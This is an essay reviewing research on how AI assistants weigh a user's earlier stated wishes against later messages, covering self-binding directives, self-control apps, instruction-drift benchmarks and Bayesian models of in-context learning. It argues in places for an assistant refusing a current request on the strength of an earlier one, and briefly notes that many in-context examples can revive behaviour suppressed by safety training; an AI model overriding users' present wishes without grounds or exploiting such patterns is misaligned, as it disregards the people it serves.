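An assistant that enforces an old wish against a competent adult is being paternalistic. In the survey by Gergel and colleagues, 65 people explained their opposition to self-binding directives. Of these, 26 regarded their thinking during illness as valid, and one claimed "the right to make decisions even if they are bad ones". If someone in a psychiatric crisis can claim that right, so can a tired student. The user did ask for the restriction, as a defender of self-binding requests will point out, but no longer endorses it, and an assistant that enforces it is putting the user's earlier wish above their current one.

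People also learn, and a common worry among the survey's respondents was that they would change their minds and not rewrite their directive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot optimises for what he valued at the start, it will encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The student's opening rule may also be a poor one, perhaps simply because the student had never tried to write from hints before.

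People who are unsure what they will need have good reason to keep their options open. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) argues that people who expect temptation should be willing to pay to commit themselves, while those who expect new information should pay for flexibility. The paper's experiment offered 357 Americans a choice between a $5 Starbucks voucher and a $7 one that required their name and favourite drink to be published on a website. They could decide at once or a week later, when they would know more about the website. In one group, waiting reduced the value of either voucher by a dollar, and 17 of 118 people (14.4%) still waited. In another, deciding at once cost a dollar, and 12 of 120 (10%) paid it to lock in the $5 voucher, which kept their details private.

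Those numbers are too small to show much of a difference. Cofone puts more weight on the finding that the share who waited rose from 22% to 61% when deciding early cost a dollar, but fell only to 14% when waiting cost a dollar. But with just 22% waiting to begin with, the share had little room to fall. Cofone also accepts that commitment helps with dieting, addiction and saving. The distinction is more useful than the data because it suggests asking what the user foresaw. A user who says "If I ask you to write it later, say no" has foreseen the message at turn 60, but not a teacher moving the deadline to tonight.

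### What users of self-control tools do

Software that helps people limit their time online provides some evidence of what happens to such commitments. Users of HabitLab, a browser extension, pick websites they want to use less, and it intervenes when they visit, with anything from a visible timer to a countdown that closes the page. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) followed 1,240 people who had chosen at least 200 times how strict HabitLab should be. Most users wanted some intervention when they installed it, but by the 200th choice 73% of this group were choosing none. Strict interventions did reduce time online, since a typical visit to Facebook lasted 135 seconds with one and 199 seconds with no intervention.

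Some of these users may have given in to temptation, while others may have met a deadline and stopped caring, or come to find the interventions more distracting than helpful. In a further study, 644 users could also choose when HabitLab would next ask them. The most common choice was to have no intervention now but be asked again on the next visit. Someone who had dropped the goal would have had more reason to ask not to be prompted for a week. Many of these users apparently wanted to keep the goal while setting it aside each time, although Kovacs and colleagues note that some may have just liked the reminder. An assistant would misread such people if it treated every "not now" as a change of mind, or if it enforced their original setting.

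How often HabitLab asked also mattered. Kovacs and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 users to see the question on every visit, half of visits, a quarter or none. Users who saw it on a quarter of visits were less likely to abandon HabitLab than those who saw it every time (hazard ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.92). Never asking was not detectably better or worse than always asking. Asking less often also lost little information. In a simulation that asked at most once a week, assuming users would repeat their last answer was right 92.8% of the time.

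*SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) tested a commitment that users could leave at will. For three weeks, 46 Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube watched its videos through an app with three versions. One opened with recommendations, one opened with a search bar and had no recommendations, and one let users switch between the two. On a seven-point scale, the switchable version scored 5.3 for satisfaction, against 4.8 for the search version and 4.2 for the one with recommendations. It also scored higher than the search version for fit with personal goals, 5.3 against 4.8, but that difference was not statistically significant. Everyone used the switchable version last, so familiarity may have raised its scores. Still, there was no sign that an easy exit ruined the commitment. Lukoff and colleagues also report that earlier studies generally found stricter tools better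 at cutting screen time, but that tools without an override can frustrate people into abandoning them.

### Four policies on the same cases

When a user's latest message conflicts with an earlier wish, an assistant could follow the latest message, hold to the earlier wish, remind the user of that wish and then comply with the latest message, or ask and wait for an answer. For example, a student wanted only hints, and a shopper told the assistant to keep a pair of boots under $200. Someone who has stopped drinking said, "if I ask you for bars, don't help me". Another user began a role-play by agreeing with the assistant that "red" means stop at once.

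| Later message | Obey the latest | Hold to the earliest | Remind, then comply | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Just write the paragraph" | writes it | gives a hint | mentions the hints rule and writes it | asks whether the rule still holds |
| "Order the $260 pair" | orders | refuses | mentions the limit and orders | asks before ordering |
| "Which bars near me are open?" | lists them | declines | mentions the earlier request and lists them | asks before listing them |
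| "Red" | stops | stops | stops | stops too late |

The policies differ least when the user says the agreed stop word, "red", because the earlier agreement gives the later message its meaning. Only the policy of asking first fails, since a stop word should work without discussion. The assistant should stop and then ask whether the user is all right. If a character in the story cries "stop, please!" instead, obeying the latest message literally would end a scene that the user may want to continue. The assistant can usually go on, because the agreement reserved "red" for stopping, though pausing to check does little harm if the plea might be the user's own.

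In the boots example, the best response depends on whether the assistant can place the order itself. If it only recommends products, a reminder beside the $260 pair gives the shopper time to reconsider. If it buys them, the shopper sees the reminder only after the purchase, so asking first is clearly better. Had the shopper written, "I got a refund, so make the limit $300", the assistant would not need to ask. Only an assistant that always held to the earliest wish would still refuse, even though the shopper had a good reason to raise the limit.

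If a student writing an essay hasn't asked to be held to an earlier wish, reminding them of it and asking whether it still stands both work. Asking is slightly better if they still want to learn, because they can't unread a paragraph they didn't want, even if they throw it away.

The person avoiding alcohol is the strongest case for holding to the earlier wish. They foresaw this request and would probably regret the result, and even Cofone, who argues for flexibility, makes an exception for addiction. Asking them to confirm the request is a weak safeguard because someone with a craving will probably say yes. They may have an innocent reason, such as meeting friends at a bar and ordering a soda, but then a refusal only means they spend a minute with a map. Giving the list to someone with a craving could contribute to a relapse. I would not extend this reasoning to the boots, where the worst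 outcome is that the user buys an expensive pair.

Suppose a student began by asking the assistant to refuse if they asked it to write their paragraph, and now writes, "I know what I said, just write it". The student remembers the earlier request and has said what they want now, so the assistant has no reason to remind them or ask. It can only comply or refuse. Refusing neither coerces nor protects the student much, because they can open a new chat without the earlier request. If the student gives a reason they didn't foresee at the start, such as the deadline moving to tonight, the assistant should write the paragraph. Otherwise it can reasonably refuse once, offer a more detailed hint, and comply if the student still insists.

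## Early statements that lose their effect without being withdrawn

When a user's wish never changes, the assistant has no competing wishes to weigh, so if the student still wants hints at turn 60 and gets a finished paragraph, the assistant has made a mistake. Researchers can count such mistakes by giving a model an instruction at the start of a conversation, leaving it unchanged and checking whether later replies follow it. Retention is the share of cases in which the model follows a statement that is still in force. If retention falls as the conversation goes on and nothing the user has said explains the fall, the model is showing conversational drift.

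### One rule for fifty turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, May 2026) uses 1,400 test conversations, each 50 turns long. Its constraints come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real chats. The researchers had a language model extract requests about form, style or structure, then filtered them. A constraint had to make sense for most tasks, which ruled out requests for a Python function. It also had to be one that models usually break when it isn't mentioned, which ruled out "Answer in proper English". And three model judges had to agree in most cases on whether a reply followed it. The 1,446 remaining constraints include "Don't use any pronouns", "Write 2 paragraphs" and "Always use emoticons in replies".

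The user's messages come from 200 invented characters, each of whom asks 50 questions over a day. No question depends on an earlier answer, and the questions are the same whatever the constraint, so they aren't designed to make the model break it. The opening message specifies how long the constraint lasts, for example with "In all your responses, make sure to adhere to this rule".

The researchers ran these questions under five regimes, which differ in when the user states constraints. They tested ten open-weight models and one commercial model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A reply counts as correct only if it follows every constraint in force at that turn. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 50.

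| Regime | What the user states | Average fall, all models | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | one constraint at turn 1 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Tuples | three constraints at turn 1 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Add | one at turn 1, then another every 10 turns, up to three | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| Replace | one at turn 1, then a new one in its place every 10 turns | 22.7 | 11.5 |
| Everything | a random mix of additions and replacements | 27.2 | 9.0 |

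Gemini, which ranked best overall, lost at most 12 points in the Single, Replace and Everything regimes. With a single constraint, GLM-4.7-Flash lost 4.5 points, while the smallest Gemma model lost 54.5.

In their abstract, Canaverde and colleagues give different figures: falls of more than 11% with one constraint, over 40% with several and more than 9% with the random mix. They don't explain the difference, but these numbers are close to Gemini's results of 10.5, 40 and 9 points, while 26 is the average for all eleven models. Their introduction mixes the two sets of figures, since its 38% for three simultaneous constraints matches the average. The smaller numbers better indicate what users of a good model could expect, while the larger ones better indicate how common the problem is.

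The 65-point fall in the Add regime is partly an effect of the scoring, because the model has one constraint to follow at turn 1 and three at turn 50. But adding constraints one at a time does seem to make them harder to follow. After the third constraint was added, average accuracy dropped below that of the Tuples regime, where models had three constraints from the start. A user who adds requirements gradually, as most people do, may therefore get worse results than one who lists them all at once.

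In the Replace regime, where the user changes their mind, average accuracy returned to about its turn 1 level each time the user stated a new constraint, so the models could still follow instructions late in a chat. *Drift No More?* (2025) likewise found, in a smaller test, that restating the original constraints brought a model back into line at once. But in the Replace regime, accuracy fell faster after replacements than after the first constraint. The last replacement came at turn 41, and nine turns later accuracy was 22.7 points below its turn 1 level. With a single constraint, accuracy took 49 turns to fall 26 points. The decline therefore can't depend only on the number of turns since the user stated a wish. The text that had built up before it probably matters too, including replies that followed other constraints.

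Some of the lost constraints may no longer have been in the context window. When a conversation outgrew a model's window, the researchers cut the oldest text, which would include a constraint from turn 1. GPT-oss-120B's conversations averaged 95,000 tokens in the Single regime, not counting its reasoning, and most of the models had windows of 128,000 to 256,000. These cuts could explain some of its 35.5-point fall but none of Gemini's, because Gemini's conversations averaged 34,000 tokens and its window holds more than a million.

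The other possible source of error is the judge, which was also GPT-oss-120B. The researchers tested it by pairing 500 constraints with 500 tasks and having two other models write answers that deliberately followed or broke each constraint. The judge correctly labelled 98.8% of the violations but only 88.3% of the compliant answers, so it was 93.55% accurate overall and too strict. If its mistakes were independent, a model that followed three constraints perfectly would pass only about 69% of the time (0.883³). Scores at any one turn are therefore too low, especially with three constraints. But a judge that is equally strict throughout can't create a fall between the first turn and the last, and would slightly understate a real one. A measured fall of 26 points would correspond to a real fall of about 30. The test used only single-message answers, so it doesn't show whether the judge is equally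 accurate on replies from late in a conversation.

The test excludes constraints on content, so it includes nothing close to the student's request. A rule about pronouns applies to every sentence the model writes, but the model has to recognise which requests "hints and no finished sentences" applies to, which may make it more likely to stop following that instruction.

### Preferences mentioned once

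People often mention a preference without asking the assistant to do anything about it. Someone who says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans will probably expect suggestions that leave out the jazz clubs. That remark is closer to a cue than to a stated intention. For the PrefEval test in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 such preferences, each with a question that a generic answer would probably get wrong. They inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chat between the preference and the question. They tested models from 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

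Accuracy in following a stated preference started at about 80% and fell below 30% when five turns separated the preference from the question. After ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time. On restaurant questions after ten turns, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 50%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored 7%.

When the models failed at ten turns, it was mainly because they didn't apply the user's earlier preferences, not because they had lost them. Adding one sentence that asked the model to consider those preferences raised accuracy on the restaurant questions to 98% for o1-preview, 91% for Gemini and 45% for Claude. Without this reminder, the usual error was a generic recommendation that showed no awareness of the preference. At 300 turns, the reminder still raised o1-preview to 98%, but Gemini and Claude stayed at 5% or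 below, apparently because they could no longer find the preference.

This helps explain why preferences faded within ten turns while constraints in the newer test lasted much longer. The preferences were tested on older models, but the statements also differed. Canaverde and colleagues told the model to follow the constraint in every reply, whereas Zhao and colleagues left it to infer that a remark about jazz was relevant to a question about travel. The student's opening message falls between the two because it gives an explicit instruction but doesn't include the words "in every reply".

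Zhao and colleagues spread additional preferences on other topics through conversations with Claude 3 Sonnet, then asked about the first preference. The model followed it more often as the number of additions rose, perhaps because they prompted it to respect preferences in general. The researchers tested this only on that model and with the reminder in place. The result is compatible with the large falls in the Add regime, where a reply had to satisfy every constraint at once rather than only the first. If a model follows each of three constraints 80% of the time, independently, it follows all three only 51% of the time.

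In *Towards Natural Personalization* (March 2026), Guo, Li and colleagues tested newer models with longer contexts. They invented 100 users with ten preferences each, and had each user express every preference in four ways: stating it directly, mentioning it explicitly in the middle of another conversation, implying it through a metaphor or rhetorical question, and revealing it gradually by describing experiences over several sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general usefulness. On 100 answers, its scores correlated closely with a human's (r = 0.88).

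GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best with direct statements, worse with mentions in passing and worst with the two implicit forms, which did not differ significantly from each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did significantly better with direct statements than with any other form. For Llama 3.3 70B and the larger Qwen3 model, the form made no consistent difference. Guo and colleagues suggest that wording had little effect on weaker models because they rarely used preferences at all in open-ended answers.

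Results also depended on the type of task. Models scored well on multiple-choice questions, but a model can sometimes guess the right option because it looks different from the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose correctly 56% of the time without seeing any of the conversation, compared with 25% expected by chance. On true-or-false versions of the same questions, it scored 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Open-ended questions showed the clearest differences between models. They are also the closest to ordinary use, where the assistant has no list of answers to choose from.

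To test length, the researchers padded the conversations from 2,000 tokens to 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000. The scores of both GPT-5 models fell significantly at every step. They fell again when the researchers kept the total at 142,000 but moved most of the padding to the end, between the user's remarks and the final question, so distance matters as well as total length. This test used only preferences that users revealed through their experiences, and a direct statement might hold up better. A small extra experiment at 142,000 tokens is weak evidence for this. The Qwen3 model, using a search tool to retrieve relevant earlier turns, scored 4.5 out of 5 for awareness of direct statements and 3.7 for preferences revealed through experience.

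### Length and what fills it

A long conversation has both more turns and more material that might compete with the user's opening request. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) includes a control that comes close to separating the two. The simulated user gave the complete request in the first message and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 when the conversation ended after the first message and 0.469 when the user's intent shifted over the same number of turns. Extra turns in themselves therefore lower the score only slightly, at least when the user keeps confirming the request, which few real users do.

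In other tests, a later request encourages the model to break the user's opening instruction. In *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Myung (2026) had the user ask for answers of at most five sentences, chat about unrelated topics for several turns, and then request something that invites a long reply, such as the entire rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire. When the limit and the question were in one message, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each kept to the limit 96% of the time. In the longer conversations, GPT-4o fell to 63% and Gemini to 89%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini fell from 93% to 24%. The question invited a long reply in both versions, so that alone can't explain the drop.

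Myung concludes that length is not the main cause, citing a peak of 96% accuracy at ten turns. But that figure comes from a different task, in which models had to choose the right tool. For the five-sentence rule, average accuracy was 40% at five turns, 38% at seven, 15% at eight and 25% at eleven. The pattern is uneven, but if anything, accuracy was somewhat lower in longer conversations. The conclusion may still be right, but these results don't establish it.

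Results for more recent models are harder to interpret. In *ToolTurns*, a November 2026 test of models that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the opening request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points, but its opening score was the lowest. The follow-ups depended on the conversation so far, so they may have been harder. The model judge also did not see the tool results from earlier requests, and might have marked down answers that correctly reused them. The decline therefore doesn't show that holding a conversation made the models perform worse.

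### Requests that arrive in pieces

In the experiment by Laban and Hayashi, the user's wish also stays the same, but the user reveals it one piece at a time. The models scored an average of 39% lower than when they received the full instruction in one message. This is larger than the drop from 90% to 65% would suggest because it averages the relative losses across all 15 models and six tasks. When a single message listed all the pieces, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so dividing the instruction into pieces explains very little of the loss.

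To see what kind of failure this was, they ran each conversation ten times and calculated two figures from the scores:

Aptitude = the 90th percentile

Unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

Aptitude measures how well a model does in a good run, and unreliability measures how much its results vary by chance. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The models could still do the tasks but often didn't. Minimizing the randomness in their word choice did not fix this. GPT-4o became very consistent on single messages, but its good and bad runs in conversation still differed by about 30 points.

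In a further experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to make results much less reliable, and splitting it into eight was not much worse. The models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on those assumptions. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between, so the earliest statement may not be the first to lose its effect. In the student's case, a preference stated at turn 20 might be at greater risk than the opening message.

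Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this diagnosis. They think the models fail because users leave things out and models fill them in with what a typical user would mean. If a model guesses wrongly and the user simply adds another fact without objecting, the model may take this as acceptance of its guess. They express the idea with a formula:

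P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation, R is the response and I is a possible intent, and the sum runs over all possible intents. P(R | I) is how likely the model is to give that response once it knows the intent, and P(I | C) is how likely it is to infer that intent from the conversation. On their view, the first term stays roughly constant and the second goes wrong.

For evidence, the researchers placed a second model, called a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, and the assistant answers only that request. Another model writes a short list of rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. These comparisons used five examples from each task, which the researchers excluded from the test.

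| Model | Full instruction in one message | Conversation | Conversation with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

These are average percentage scores on four tasks. For GPT-5.2, the table gives the mean of the four published full-instruction scores because the printed average of 92.7 doesn't match them. Rewriting recovered around 60% of the lost performance in each case, and results varied less from run to run. But a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5. If the model had merely forgotten the facts, retrieving them should have helped more.

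The experiment shows that much of the loss is avoidable, but not why it occurs. Rewriting makes the user's intent explicit, but it also removes the assistant's earlier replies from what the assistant reads. Under one of the published rules, the mediator ignores the AI's responses. Laban and Hayashi would expect this to help too, because they found that models rely too heavily on their earlier attempts. In one of their tests, the user repeated every fact in a final message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it received the same facts as a list with no conversation before them. The earlier conversation therefore still lowered the score when the latest message contained every fact.

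Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intent. They note that relative performance was similar across models of very different sizes in the earlier results. They describe the degradation as about 60%, but that seems to be the share of performance the models kept, since the average loss was 39%. GPT-5.2's low score in conversation supports the narrower point that a newer model isn't automatically better at this. But in these tests the user has stated every necessary fact by the end, and the mediator can write a usable request from the transcript with the help of some general rules, so most of the information must have been in the conversation. A better model could presumably learn to do the same.

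The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because unreliability describes how the scores vary and a mistaken guess about intent is one possible reason they do. The results are hard to compare directly because Liu and colleagues dropped two of the six tasks and had the user reveal facts in a fixed, logical order. A cleaner test would delete the assistant's replies without rewriting the user's messages, and separately rewrite the messages while keeping the replies. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar decline on questions, both when models answered from memory and when they could search documents. Better access to facts raised scores but did not eliminate the decline.

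Rewriting would help the student only if the mediator already understood whether a student who asks "can you make this flow?" wants hints or a finished paragraph. Each task in the experiments has one correct answer, so the researchers can tell when the mediator chooses wrong.

### Attention to the opening instruction

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed an attention-based explanation of what happens inside a model when an early instruction loses its effect. They studied system prompts, which appear at about the same point in the transcript as a user's opening wish.

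In one experiment, researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French". They then went back through the conversation, replaced one message at a time with a test question, and used a short program to check whether the answer followed the instruction. In a set of 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own instruction less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it had never received and could only have picked up from the replies.

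They then measured attention in a smaller model from the same family. If the system prompt s is |s| tokens long and αᵢ is the weight on token i when the model has t tokens to consider, the prompt's share of attention is

π(t) = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_|s|

This share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply after the other speaker added a message. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have been |s|/t and would have shrunk a little with every new token.

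Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for these steps. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. For a simplified transformer that omits several components of a real one, they prove that if the prompt's arrows all lie within a narrow cone, the tokens the model generates stay close to that cone. Another speaker's words can point in any direction, so each new message widens the range of directions, and the prompt's arrows cover a smaller share of it.

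The researchers write that their measurements show "merely the co-occurrence" of falling attention and falling compliance. Both fall as a conversation gets longer, so they would coincide even if something else, such as the other speaker's style, caused the model to drift. The published plot shows only one of the many attention operations in a 7-billion-parameter model, over 12 conversations, while the main evidence of drift comes from the 70-billion-parameter version. A low attention weight on a prompt to reply in French, for example, also doesn't prove that the prompt has lost its influence, because earlier replies in French can still reinforce it.

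To test for a causal effect, they changed the attention directly. Their method, split-softmax, replaces the system prompt's share of attention, π, with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the weight on everything else to compensate. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. This made Llama 2 70B follow its instructions more consistently, but stronger adjustments lowered its score on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped, and worked better late in the conversation.

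This shows that more attention to an instruction can strengthen its effect. It doesn't show that the natural decline in attention weakened the instruction, since added attention might overcome drift from any cause. Zhao and colleagues found a similar association. After they trained a small model to respect preferences, it paid more attention to the part of the conversation that contained them. In September 2026, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* still described attention decay as a hypothesis, though it also cited newer work arguing that transformers have no way to increase their focus on a task as distractions accumulate. A more direct test would reduce attention to the instruction in a short conversation to the level normally seen in a long one, then check whether the model breaks the instruction as often as it does in long conversations.

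## Explicit statements weighed against accumulated cues

Fading attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the text that builds up after an instruction also influences the model's responses. The student's dozens of requests for better wording are cues about what they want now, and enough of them could reasonably outweigh one sentence from the start of the chat. The assistant's finished sentences reveal very little about what the student wants, but a model that simply continues the pattern doesn't distinguish them from the student's requests.

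### One instruction against fifty contrary replies

The many-shot effect is easiest to isolate when only the assistant's replies form the pattern. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) began each conversation with a user instruction that applied to every answer, such as translating into Russian. They then added 1 to 50 scripted exchanges in which the user asked something new and the assistant broke the instruction in the same way each time, for example by translating into French. Then the model answered one more question on its own. The user never asked for French, so the right answer was always in Russian.

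Some instructions asked for a fixed phrase, such as "USA" in reply to everything, while the scripted replies were all "EU". Others asked for full replies in a particular language, tone or programming language. The table shows how often five of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths, and how many contrary replies it took before they followed it 50% of the time or less.

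| Model | Fixed phrase: followed | Contrary replies needed | Full replies: followed | Contrary replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | more than 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B without reasoning | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |

The 13 models averaged 27% for fixed phrases and 43% for full replies. Scores on two standard benchmarks did not significantly predict which models would hold out.

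Full replies may have held up better because they require the model to think about the question, or because no two of them are alike. Camassa and Shiller separated these explanations by giving three models two further tasks. In the first, the models labelled each question "science" or "humanities", which required reading it but produced one-word answers. They gave in about as easily as they did with fixed phrases. In the second, they stated facts on a set topic, whatever the question, which produced varied answers. They resisted at least as well as in the ordinary tasks, so variety seems to matter more than thinking about the question. This is mildly encouraging for the essay chat, where every rewritten sentence is different, but even with varied replies, Claude Opus 4.6 was down to 50% or less after 22 replies.

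The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the fixed phrase 87% of the time when it was true or agreed with the model's training, as with "The earth is round", but only 6% of the time when it was false or went against that training, as with "I hate being helpful". Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2 from 57% to 92% on full replies and Hermes-4 from 4% to 60%, although Hermes-4 sometimes reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then copied the pattern anyway.

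A single cue can override an explicit instruction if it bears directly on that instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told a model to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". When the model then had to complete sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray", it gave the substitute word (here "letter") an average probability of 59%, up from 0%. Adding one ordinary sentence after the instruction, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", was enough to make the model prefer the usual word again. A sentence that used the new meaning, such as "The letter eats crumbs", changed almost nothing. Without the instruction, neither kind of sentence had much effect.

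The reversal appeared in a single model, Qwen2.5-14B, and wasn't clearly disobedience, because the instruction was about how to read a word and the test measured which word the model produced. Still, it suggests that counting cues is too crude. A student's message saying "thanks, I've put your paragraph straight in" doesn't fit the hints rule, and it may carry more weight than several messages that do, such as a pasted sentence with a request for "something less clumsy".

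### Examples as evidence

Many researchers explain in-context learning with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities as evidence arrives. On this account, a model starts with some idea of how likely each possible task is, and every example shifts probability towards the tasks that would have produced it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, write this as

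p(T | D) = p(D | T) · ρ(T) / Σ p(D | T′) · ρ(T′)

Here T is a task, D is the text so far, and the sum runs over all possible tasks T′. The prior, ρ(T), is the probability of the task before any examples, and p(D | T) is how likely the text would be if T were the task. For two tasks and n similar examples of the first, they derive a formula for the probability that the model gives to one more example of the same kind:

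p(next) = (ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn))

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of each example under the two tasks, and K measures how much the model learns from an example. The formula implies that the odds between the tasks after n examples are

(ρ₁ / ρ₂) × (P₁ / P₂)^(Kn)

Each example therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor. If P₁ is larger than P₂, enough examples will overcome the initial ρ₁, however small it is. In the same way, many examples can bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

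Arora and colleagues tested the formula on small models they had trained on artificial data. When fitted to the first 5% of each learning curve, it predicted the rest better than three rival formulas did. On seven public models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, it had no such advantage, and a simple S-shaped curve fitted slightly better. They conclude that the behaviour of real models is compatible with the Bayesian account but does not prove it.

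Later work found that examples add up more slowly than this. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the logarithm of the odds after N examples as

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

The starting point, b, is negative if the model is disinclined to follow the pattern, γ is the strength of each example, and α is a discount. If α is zero, every example counts equally, and if α is between zero and one, later examples add less than earlier ones. The odds are even when

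N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

The researchers showed three small open models up to 128 yes-or-no answers that matched a particular character, then measured how likely the next answer was to match it too. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability rose slowly at first, then quickly around N*, then levelled off. The formula's predictions correlated closely with the model's behaviour on held-out data (r = 0.98). But the researchers fitted the formula to averages over many conversations, so it doesn't predict the turn at which the probability will rise sharply in a particular conversation.

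Models don't necessarily weigh every kind of evidence well. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, among models without chat training, larger ones updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem than smaller ones. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which tested models in repeated games, found that this ability deteriorated over long interactions. Llama 3.1 70B revised its beliefs by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little in later ones. In a long chat, such a model might be slow to adjust when a user changes their mind.

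A model could also apply the theorem perfectly and still make the wrong choice, because the theorem doesn't determine what the hypotheses are about. Fifty French replies strongly support the hypothesis that this transcript shows an assistant translating into French, but they barely support the hypothesis that the user wants French, since the only evidence for that is the lack of complaint. To follow the user's active intent, an assistant needs to update the hypothesis about the user, using what the user wrote.

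### The essay chat in odds

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the student's opening message sets odds of 99 to 1 that they want only hints. Suppose also that each later request for rewording is 1.2 times as likely if the student now wants finished text as it is if they still want only hints. This ratio is close to 1 because a student who is learning to write also asks about wording. If the requests are independent, the odds for "hints only" after n of them are 99 / 1.2ⁿ.

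| Requests for rewording | Odds (hints only : finished text) | Probability of hints only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 : 1 | 99% |
| 13 | 9.3 : 1 | 90% |
| 25 | 1.04 : 1 | 51% |
| 26 | 1 : 1.16 | 46% |
| 40 | 1 : 14.8 | 6% |

The odds pass even at the 26th request, although it is no more telling than the first.

The result depends far more on the ratio than on the starting odds. If the opening message were ten times as convincing, with odds of 999 to 1, a change of mind would become more likely than not at the 38th request instead of the 26th. With the original odds, it would take 49 requests if each were only 1.1 times as likely from a student who had changed their mind as from one who hadn't, and 12 if the ratio were 1.5. Nobody has measured these ratios for real students. An assistant that misjudges them slightly could be badly wrong after forty turns, even if it had read the opening message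 correctly.

Other messages can be evidence that the student still wants hints. If "wait, let me try that one myself" is five times as likely to come from a student who still wants hints as from one who doesn't, it offsets about nine requests for rewording. An assistant that counts only the requests that fit the new pattern will overestimate the odds that the student's intention has changed.

The assistant can also ask what the student wants, so it needn't switch from hints to finished text at even odds. Suppose that writing a paragraph for a student who wanted hints is as bad as giving hints to one who wanted a paragraph, and that an unnecessary question does a fifth as much harm as either. Asking is then best whenever both possibilities have a probability above 20%. With the numbers above, the assistant should keep giving hints up to the 17th request, ask at any point from the 18th to the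 32nd, and write the text from the 33rd if it still hasn't asked. OpenAI's procedure lacks this kind of threshold, but setting one requires estimates of the probabilities and relative harms.

### Requests that count for less

The calculation treats every request as independent evidence, which is often wrong. Suppose the student is working late and tired. Tiredness makes requests for rewording more likely all evening, whatever the student wants from the essay as a whole. Once the assistant has seen a few, the rest add little evidence because they have the same cause.

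Survey statisticians use a simple formula for correlated answers, and it gives a rough idea of the effect here. If the average correlation between requests is r, then n requests are worth about as much as

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the student's forty requests count as about eight, and the odds are still 22 to 1 for hints. Under this formula m can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 in this case, so the odds never fall below 16 to 1 however many requests the student makes that evening. The same forty requests spread over two weeks would have less in common and would count for more.

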